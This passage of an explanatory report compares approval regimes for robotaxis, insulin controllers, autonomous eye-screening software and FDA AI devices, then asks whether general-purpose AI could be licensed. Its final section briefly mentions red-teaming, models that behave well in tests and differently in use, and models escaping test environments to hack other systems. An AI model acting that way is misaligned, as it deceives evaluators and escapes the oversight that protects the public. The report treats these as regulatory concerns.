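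Cruise made matters worse by leaving the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. As with GM's ignition switch, the regulator depended on the company to explain what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

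### A Waymo update that may not have worked

Waymo's cars had a different problem. They would slow or stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drive past it while children might be crossing. No collisions were reported. Waymo said it had updated the software in all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, so when it filed a recall on 10 December, it thought the repair was already finished.

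A year later, NHTSA was asking whether the software update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* dates the new inquiry to 6 November 2026 and places earlier incidents in Atlanta and Austin. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations may mean a later change worked, but police don't see every car that illegally passes a school bus.

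A software update can reach every car within days, while ordinary recalls leave about a quarter of vehicles unrepaired. But a completed update shows only that the cars have the new software. Replacing a broken switch removes the faulty part, but after changing a driving rule, engineers still have to show that the car behaves properly around buses on all sorts of streets. NHTSA doesn't test this before it accepts the recall.

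Waymo has since had a similar experience with roadworks. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that it recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because some had driven into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that they had driven past ramp-closure signs. That November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying that three more cars had entered construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car holding back traffic.

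Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing the fix for closed lanes. The state had acted before the company had a remedy, without having to prove a defect first.

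### How many miles would prove safety

Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers is hard because fatal crashes are rare per mile driven. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same zero-failure arithmetic that applies to defibrillator recordings, a company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death for the company to be 95 percent confident that their death rate was no higher than that.

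Measuring the death rate takes far longer. The margin of error is roughly 1.96 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of deaths, so a company needs to record about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. If its cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have to drive 8 billion miles to reach that number.

The distance needed to show an improvement depends on how large the improvement is:

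| True reduction in deaths | Miles for an 80 percent chance of showing it |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | About 15 billion |
| 80 percent | About 600 million |

Human drivers would cause about seven deaths in 600 million miles. Driverless cars with an 80 percent lower death rate would most likely cause one or two. Two or fewer deaths would be convincing evidence that the cars are safer, because human drivers would do that well only about one time in 40. A company whose cars are much safer than human drivers can therefore prove it in a realistic time, while one whose cars are only modestly safer may never be able to.

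The calculation assumes that the cars and the roads stay the same. Companies change their software every few weeks, and an update could make the cars more dangerous in ways that data from earlier miles can't show. Restarting the count after each update would make proof impossible, so regulators have to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. The FDA faces the same question when a company changes an approved defibrillator.

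### What the crash rates show so far

Because there are too few deaths to compare, researchers count injuries, which are much more common. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The paper covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January of that year. It adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars drove most and for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

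Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85 percent fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death. The last figure is based on two crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 44 to 98 percent, even if the human rate is exactly right. Waymo's later figures, for 96 million miles up to June 2025, show 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80 percent fewer with any injury.

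An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re looked at liability claims, which take account of who was to blame, over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than human drivers in the same places. The advantage was almost as large over people driving recent models, many of which have AEB, so newer equipment doesn't explain most of it.

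Waymo's staff took part in all of this work, and only Waymo has the full record of its miles. The human averages also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi that is safer than the average may not be safer than a sober, careful driver. But the differences are large and appear in both police and insurance data, and a modest error in the benchmark wouldn't erase them. On city streets, Waymo's cars very probably injure far fewer people than human drivers would.

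The evidence doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025. It also doesn't establish whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about one death in 96 million miles. Cars with a low crash rate can still drive dangerously. Passing a stopped school bus, for example, usually doesn't affect the crash statistics unless a child steps out.

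### Approval before the car goes on the road

Congress has considered asking for more evidence in advance. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in the House in early 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. It would also raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should measure automated driving, as a first step towards tests of particular driving skills.

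Countries that use type approval have gone further. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, lets authorities approve systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It initially limited these systems to 37 mph, but a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 81 mph. Authorities test the car and also audit how the company develops and checks the system. In January 2026, a working party endorsed a draft UN regulation that would apply this approach to automated driving in general. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests on tracks and real roads, and monitoring after the sale.

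Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The company behind the vehicle must take responsibility for how it drives, and a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is in control. The government can suspend an authorisation, and inspectors can investigate what went wrong in an incident without assigning blame.

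The British standard is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than the average used in the Waymo studies, because it excludes drunk and reckless drivers. It is also harder to measure, since crash records don't show how careful a driver usually is. The government expects the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027, and will have to decide by then what evidence is enough to show that a vehicle meets the standard.

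## Insulin controllers and diagnostic software

A company needs the FDA's permission before it can sell software that doses insulin, although no federal agency has to approve the software that drives a robotaxi. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar), so they have to take it for life. If they take too little, their glucose rises, which can make the blood dangerously acidic within a day or so and damages the eyes and kidneys over years. Too much insulin lowers glucose, and a severe low can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death, sometimes during sleep.

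### From sensor to dose

An automated insulin system typically consists of a pump, a continuous glucose monitor and software to control them, according to the FDA. The monitor's sensor sits under the skin and sends a reading about every five minutes, so the software makes up to 288 decisions a day. Most of these decisions change the dose only slightly, and the software can correct an error after the next reading. But insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered, and it keeps working for several hours.

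Caffrey (2019), in *Tandem Gets FDA Clearance for Insulin Pump System*, describes one such controller, Control-IQ, which tries to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the pump accordingly. These are its ordinary settings, which change during sleep and exercise:

| Forecast glucose (mg/dL) | What the controller does |
|---|---|
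| Above 180 | Gives an extra correction dose, at most once an hour |
| Above 160 | Raises the background flow of insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the flow the user's doctor programmed |
| Below 112.5 | Reduces the flow |
| Below 70 | Stops the flow |

The size of a full correction depends on how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose:

full correction = (forecast glucose − target) ÷ fall per unit.

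Control-IQ calculates the dose needed to bring forecast glucose down to 110 mg/dL, then gives 60 percent of it. Suppose the forecast is 230, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, and no insulin is still active from earlier doses. The full correction is 3 units, and the controller gives 1.8. If the sensor was reading 80 too high, the forecast should have been 150. The full dose would then lower glucose to 30, which could kill, while the reduced dose would lower it to 78, just inside the safe range. The controller also caps each correction at 6 units and stops if the user has received half a normal day's insulin within two hours.

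Engineers call these systems "hybrid" because the user still has to enter meals into the pump and approve the mealtime doses, while the controller sets the other doses automatically. Food raises glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it, so a controller that waited for the sensor to detect a meal would always dose too late.

### The first hybrid system

The FDA approved the first hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016 as a class III device with a PMA. Its main study, which Bergenstal and colleagues published that year, followed 124 people aged 14 to 75. The participants used the pump for two weeks with the automatic mode off, then for three months with it on.

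The share of time participants spent in the target range rose from 67 to 72 percent, a gain of about 1.3 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.9 to 3.3 percent, so the improvement didn't come from just giving everyone more insulin. Nobody had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin.

The study had no control group, and people who join a trial often look after their diabetes better because someone is watching. It was also short. Participants' time in the study totaled 12,389 days, or about 34 years, so by the rule of three the result is compatible with a rate as high as one severe low for every 11 years of use. The FDA required Medtronic to run another study after approval, and warned against using the system in children under seven or in anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day.

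In ordinary use, the system's alarms and requests for finger-prick tests wore people down. The trial's participants had kept the automatic mode on for a median of 87 percent of the time. But at a Stanford clinic, Lal and colleagues found in 2019 that about a third of patients who started using it stopped within a year.

### Moving the controller to the middle class

According to Drug Discovery News' *A new diabetes management option*, before 2019 the FDA had approved automatic dosing software only as part of a fixed class III system. Before a company could offer users a better sensor, it had to take the new combination back to the agency. The FDA addressed this by classifying the parts separately. It already had class II categories for glucose sensors and pumps that can work with other companies' products, and on 13 December 2019 it added one for the controller. Tandem had requested that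 classification for Control-IQ five months earlier, through the De Novo process.

In return for the lower class, makers have to meet "special controls". FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists them beside the risks they address, including these:

| Risk | What the maker has to provide |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Clinical data, software testing and a plan for training users |
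| Lost contact with the sensor or pump | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after the interruption |
| Poor performance by a connected device | Limits on which sensors and pumps the controller will work with |
| A malfunction nobody can explain | A stored record of commands, alarms, faults and lost connections |
| Different results in children | A warning against use in children unless data show it is safe |

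The stored record is compulsory and serves the same purpose as a car's crash recorder. The controller's maker must also agree with the makers of the sensor and pump on who handles complaints and investigates accidents, since a user whose glucose drops sharply can't tell which company's part failed.

The order sets no minimum for how well the controller must manage glucose. It repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which lets the agency decide how much to demand. The separate rule for sensors is much more exact. For example, a maker must show with 95 percent confidence that more than 87 percent of readings fall within 20 percent of the true value.

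Control-IQ had the better trial, although Class II sounds like a lower standard of proof. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing, and followed them for six months. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 percent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis because of a pump problem.

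Later makers may not have to match that. An FDA official quoted in Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) said equivalent controllers could now use the 510(k) process. They still have to meet the special controls, which makes this route safer than comparison with an old device that no regulator ever assessed. According to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*, the agency also warned that the controller could still calculate a wrong dose or deliver one late.

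### Recalls of pumps and phone apps

The most serious recalls of these systems have mostly involved the equipment around the dosing algorithm. In 2020 the FDA put Medtronic's recall of 322,005 pumps, including the 670G, in its most serious class. A plastic ring that held the insulin cartridge in place could break, which could make the pump deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic knew of 2,175 injuries and one death among users of these pumps, though the ring may not have caused all of them.

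Phone apps brought new kinds of failure. In 2023 Insulet corrected its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones, which could drop a decimal point typed as the first character of a dose. Someone who entered .5 units could get 5. The next year Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. Each restart made the phone contact the pump again, and the repeated contact drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped giving insulin. The recall affected about 86,000 users in the United States, and Tandem had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths.

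The special controls require a maker to test what happens when the phone, pump and sensor lose contact, but the problem in the Tandem case was that the devices communicated too often.

### Software that reads an eye photograph alone

High glucose damages the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors catch the disease early. People with diabetes should have regular eye examinations, but many skip them because they require a separate visit to a specialist.

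On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both of the patient's eyes and send the pictures to the software. If the pictures are clear enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months. No human approves the result. A wrong one threatens the patient's sight, but not usually their life.

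Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience with eye cameras and received four hours of training. For comparison, professional photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results.

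| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software gives a negative result | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4 percent and specificity 89.5 percent, above the goals of 85 and 82.5 percent that the investigators had set before they began. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82 percent, so the true figure could be below the goal. The table also leaves out 33 people whose photographs the software couldn't use, about 4 percent of those with a full comparison.

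If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find 87 of them, miss 13 and send 94 people without it to a specialist. Only 48 percent of the people it referred would have the disease. That is acceptable for screening, since an unnecessary referral means an extra appointment, whereas a defibrillator's mistake can mean an unnecessary shock. The 13 missed patients are worse off than those referred unnecessarily, especially if they skip other eye examinations because of a negative result.

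The FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 and over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. It isn't for people who already have symptoms such as blurred vision, or who have had certain eye treatments. Pregnant women shouldn't rely on it either, because retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy. The software also doesn't detect glaucoma or other eye diseases that a specialist might notice.

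The trial measured the software's accuracy, not whether fewer people went blind. There is better evidence that the software gets people examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate examination by the software or a referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 percent of the second. At those rates, software with 87 percent sensitivity would find more cases than a specialist who reads images perfectly, because the specialist would examine only 22 of every 100 patients.

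### How this differs from software that advises a doctor

Most diagnostic software only advises. It may mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram, or move a brain scan with a possible stroke to the top of a radiologist's list. A doctor still reads the image and can overrule the software. Some advisory software isn't legally a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2016 law exempts certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals if they can independently review the basis for those recommendations.

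Autonomous and advisory software need different evidence. A trial of autonomous software can compare its answers with the correct diagnoses. With advisory software, the result depends on how doctors use the advice, so the best test measures their accuracy with and without it. A doctor may catch the software's mistakes, but may also defer to it or stop looking carefully at the parts of an image it hasn't marked. If doctors mostly accept the advice, the software is in practice making the decision, although regulators reviewed it as an assistant.

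Autonomy also makes it harder to blame the user. A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't check IDx-DR's result, just as a bystander can't check an AED's. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its errors.

### Algorithms that change

The 2018 eye software was "locked", meaning that the same image always produced the same answer until the company released a new version. Training on more examples can usually improve software that learns from data, and its results may get worse if it isn't updated as cameras, patients or medical practice change.

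*RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026) gives an example of how large this second effect can be. It describes software trained to sort FDA recall records by severity. On records picked at random from the same years as its training data, the software scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that counts each severity class equally. On records from later years, it scored 0.46. This software isn't used to treat patients, but a diagnostic program has the same difficulty with images unlike those it was trained on.

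Under the ordinary rules, a company that retrains a device's software may need a PMA supplement if the device was approved, or a new 510(k) if it was cleared. A company that improves its software every few months must either spend much of its time on applications or leave patients with the older version. Congress provided an alternative in 2022 by authorizing predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA reviews a set of future changes before the company makes them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency had accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before it had a specific law or guidance on them.

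The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, dated August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of each intended change, specific enough for the agency to assess it.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change. It covers the data the company will collect, how it will retrain the software, what results the new version must achieve and how users will receive the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one might affect another.

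The company submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA authorises the two together. The company can then make a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device remains safe and effective. The company has to record the test results and may have to update the label or notify users.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company that sells eye software like IDx-DR wants to retrain it on more photographs and let clinics use a second camera. The company's plan requires a test on 400 people with retinopathy and 1,000 without, all from clinics that supplied no training images. The new version passes only if its 95 percent confidence intervals lie entirely above 82 percent for sensitivity and 88 percent for specificity. It must also find at least 85 percent of cases with each camera.

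The retrained version finds 364 of the 400 cases, or 91 percent, with an interval from about 88 to 94. It correctly clears 930 of the 1,000 healthy people, or 93 percent, with a lower limit of about 91. Both results pass easily. But the software finds only 80 of the 100 cases photographed with the second camera. The overall score is high because it finds 284 of the 300 photographed with the old one. Under the plan, the company can't release this version for the second camera.

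A company whose software fails the test might retrain it and try again, but repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing a single test. Over 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one such version passes is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent. Reusing the same test images wouldn't solve this, because the company would gradually fit its software to them. A good protocol therefore has to specify how many attempts are allowed and where the fresh test data will come from.

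| Change the company wants | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more photographs | Follow the plan and pass the test |
| Add the second camera | Follow the plan and pass the test for that camera |
| Add a third camera that the plan doesn't mention | Get the plan amended, or apply for the change if it needs review |
| Screen for glaucoma as well | Submit a new application |
| Lower the required sensitivity | Go back to the FDA |

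The law also limits how far products can drift through a chain of 510(k)s. A competitor comparing its product with the eye software has to use the version the FDA cleared, not a later one modified under the company's plan. But the FDA doesn't normally check each test result before the new version is used on patients, so the plan's reliability depends on the quality of its protocol and the company's honesty in following it.

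### What the public record shows about the evidence

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 76 percent are in radiology. The FDA compiles the list from public information and doesn't present it as complete. The FDA cleared most of the devices through the 510(k) process, and most advise a professional instead of acting alone.

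*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent) and stated that there had been none for another 24 percent. Of the 505 studies, only 41 were clearly prospective, meaning they were planned before the data were collected, and 12 were randomised. Fewer than a third reported results separately for men and women.

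Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, looked for evidence on six aspects of trustworthy AI, such as whether the software works equally well for different groups of patients and at different hospitals. They reported that 128 of 519 summaries, or 25 percent, had none. This figure understates the problem because they had already excluded 586 of the original 1,105 summaries for containing no relevant evidence. With those included, 714 of 1,105, or 65 percent, had no evidence on any of the six.

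The share of the 519 with evidence on fairness rose from 13 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2025. Over the same years, the share with evidence on how people use the software fell from 36 to 16 percent.

Both audits rely on what companies made public, and the FDA's reviewers see much more, so a study missing from a summary doesn't prove that nobody did one. Some devices may not need such a study, since a program that only sharpens an image can be tested on stored scans. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the public summaries, and it usually couldn't tell from them whether the software would work on its own patients.

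#### Early recalls

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices, about 6 percent, had 182 recalls between them, most commonly for a wrong diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls). About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to have a recall. This would be expected if testing catches faults, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

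A recall rate of 6 percent isn't alarming, but it is a poor measure of how many faults remain, because a company can recall software only after somebody notices that it is giving wrong answers. The role of software can also be hard to see from the FDA's labels. Atalay and Yigit-Sert studied 54,165 recall records for devices of all kinds. Their "software" category covered only 0.7 percent of the records, but they counted faults in software design under "design", which covered 27 percent.

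### FDA policy in late 2026

The FDA still regulates AI devices under the same three classes as other devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices and how to manage the devices after sale. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 but didn't finish it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

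Generative AI produces text or images, and can answer the same question differently each time. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses it by September 2026. The agency has given a few such products "breakthrough" status, which gives their makers closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell. A pilot programme also lets some companies offer digital products without the usual authorisation while they collect data on patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

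On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper would rank risk on two scales, one for how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be and one for how much the software does by itself. The second scale runs from giving information, to directing a person's action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy.

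The proposed testing resembles a doctor's training. A device would first be tested on standard sets of questions or cases. It would then undergo a clinical check, such as running alongside real care without influencing it while clinicians judge its answers. This approach suits software with too many possible inputs to test one by one, but a good score is weak evidence of how the software would handle the questions left out. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't said how much testing each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the three device classes.

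### More proof before sale, or more monitoring after it

The paper's most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking devices by risk, but warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Companies that favour lighter review can also point out that a trial of one version may be little evidence about the version on sale a year later. The FDA has considered dropping the 510(k) requirement for several types of AI radiology software.

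People who want more evidence before authorisation can point to the audits and to the recalls within a year of it. They also doubt that the monitoring will happen. One group quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* complained that the 2025 draft encourages monitoring without requiring it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but that "that's not always happening". *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that organisations representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. According to Lenz, the FDA has previously offered to accept less early evidence in exchange for later data, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

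The trade seems reasonable for a product like an insulin controller, because the sensor records the result of every dose. If an update makes the software worse, time in range will fall within days, and the company can see the drop across thousands of users. The trade is much riskier for screening software. A patient with a false negative goes home and usually has no other test for a year, so the clinic's records look the same whether the software is working or not.

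The only way to find these errors is to have specialists re-examine people whom the software cleared. If its sensitivity fell from 87 to 77 percent in the clinic where 10 percent of patients have retinopathy, the share of negative results that are wrong would rise from about 1.5 to 2.7 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, a company would need specialists to re-examine roughly 1,000 of the patients the software cleared. That is more people than the 2018 trial analysed, and the company would have to repeat the re-examinations whenever it wanted to know whether the software still worked.

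## Whether general-purpose AI could be approved like a device

The FDA can review a generative AI product when its maker sells it for a stated medical purpose. The underlying model usually has no such purpose. It may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chest pain, and no federal law requires approval before its release. In 2023 the researcher Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an FDA-like system for AI that companies deploy on a large scale. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly argued that year for licensing the most powerful models.

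### A veto that depends on tests

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "FDA-like" approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. A 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to report certain test results, but it wasn't approval regulation because it gave the government no veto over release.

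The two parts strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to make its decision. The company tests more because the regulator usually wants more certainty before a launch than the company does.

Suppose a company thinks its product is 60 percent likely to be safe and would happily sell it on those odds. A safe product always passes a certain kind of test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. After *n* independent passes, the probability that the product is safe is

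0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^*n*).

A regulator that demands a 95 percent probability of safety will approve a product only after it passes four tests in a row, which brings the probability to 96 percent. The company would have run no tests without the regulator, but now 15 of every 16 unsafe products fail at least once and stay off the market.

Companies also have a reason to behave well after an approval. A drug maker earns most from its newest products, so it will soon need FDA approval again. AI companies replace their models even faster, so they would need a regulator's approval again sooner.

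### Where the fit fails

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that made this system workable for drugs and devices. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the companies, measure the risks, and observe testing and development. An AED's shock algorithm meets these conditions fairly easily, but a general-purpose model meets some of them only partly.

#### The product

The FDA approves a particular AED for a particular kind of patient. If the maker changes the algorithm, the rules for supplements determine what it must file. With a general-purpose model, it is hard to tell what counts as a new product. A customer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, or connect it to software that lets it run programs and work through long tasks. Either change may give it abilities the developer never tested. A new model may also differ so little from the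 last one that a second full review would be pointless.

Some legislators have used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models a law should cover. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore be covered if a developer substantially modified it using 2 × 10^25 more.

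That threshold on training computation is much easier to apply than a judgement about danger, but it can become a less reliable guide to danger over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as those at today's threshold will need only an eighth as much in three years, and will fall below the threshold. Connecting a model to new tools can also extend its abilities with no extra training.

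Unclear product boundaries also weaken the evidence. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug or received the same implant. Regulators may learn little about one company's version of a model from an incident involving another company's version, because the two have different instructions and tools.

#### The companies

The developers of the largest models are about as easy to find as the makers of AEDs, because few companies can afford to train such models. But other companies often deploy the models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies may make choices that change a model's risks, yet lack the expertise and inside information to test it rigorously. Licensed doctors control much of how patients use approved medical products, but no profession does the same for AI.

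#### The risks

An AED's algorithm can make only two kinds of error, and its maker can measure both on recordings of known heart rhythms. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model could do harm, let alone a probability for each. Carpenter and Ezell regard this as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI the way the FDA approves drugs.

Even a known harm can be too rare to measure by sampling. Suppose people have 500 million conversations a day with a model, and it gives lethal advice in one of every 100 million, or five times a day. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 million conversations without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 100 million. The tester would also have to recognise a failure if one occurred.

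Sampling is even less useful for assessing the risk of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording the request until the model complies, and a regulator can learn almost nothing about how long that would take from the failure rate in ordinary conversations. AEDs don't have this problem, because patients' heart rhythms aren't chosen to fool the device.

Testers therefore use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that check whether a financial institution would survive an imagined crisis. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a defibrillator, an AI model may also learn during training to behave well in tests and differently in use.

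Testers can measure some of what matters, such as whether a model can find serious flaws in software, and a regulator could treat a high score as a warning. Drug regulators also rely on indirect measures, such as accepting a shrinking tumour as a sign that patients will live longer. But they can eventually check whether patients do live longer, while AI testers have no record of catastrophes to check their scores against.

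#### Testing and development

A drug company can hardly run a large clinical trial in secret, because it needs the FDA's permission and the cooperation of hospitals. Selling an unapproved drug is also difficult, since insurers generally won't pay for it. But an AI company can test a model on its own servers without any outsider knowing, so it could run an evaluation ten times and report only the best result.

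Large training runs are harder to hide because they need enormous data centres, whose operators could report them. Such reporting would still miss smaller runs and many runs abroad.

An AI model can also do harm during development, before there is anything to sell. Thieves can copy an unreleased model, and a model may escape its test environment, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

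Requiring approval at the point of sale comes too late for this, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring it before a large training run. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it could only judge the company's precautions and earlier models, which is a weaker basis for a decision than a clinical trial.

### The case for a gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts about whether the FDA's methods would suit foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on. Its report, *Safe before sale* (2023), concludes that these models are at least as complex as class III devices and more novel, with risks that could be just as severe. It recommends requiring developers to notify regulators of large training runs and to pass an approval gate, including an outside audit, before release. In high-risk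 fields, each application would have to pass a second gate.

The second gate partly solves the problem of the undefined product, because a medical or financial regulator can assess whether a model is good enough for a particular job even though no regulator can say whether it is safe for everything.

In its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, valued the FDA's system for making companies produce information as well as for keeping products off the market. That information is probably the best reason to require approval before release. A company that can release a model without showing regulators anything has little incentive to search thoroughly for dangers, because the search would mostly give it reasons to delay its product. If it needs approval, it can't sell the model until it has done the search.

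The missing conditions may also be a smaller obstacle than they seem, because regulation helped create them for drugs. Trials are visible partly because the law makes companies register a drug before testing it on people. Carpenter and Ezell write that under a 1906 law the federal government could inspect and remove most drugs only after they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as statistics and trial methods improved. An AI regulator could likewise begin with registration and the power to remove a model, then require approval before release once the tests were good enough to justify it.

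Carpenter and Ezell admit that the first severe disaster may be hard to recover from. People who think such a disaster could happen within a few years will want a veto now, even one based on poor tests, while those who expect smaller and more gradual harms can wait for better tests.

### Objections to licensing, and the replies

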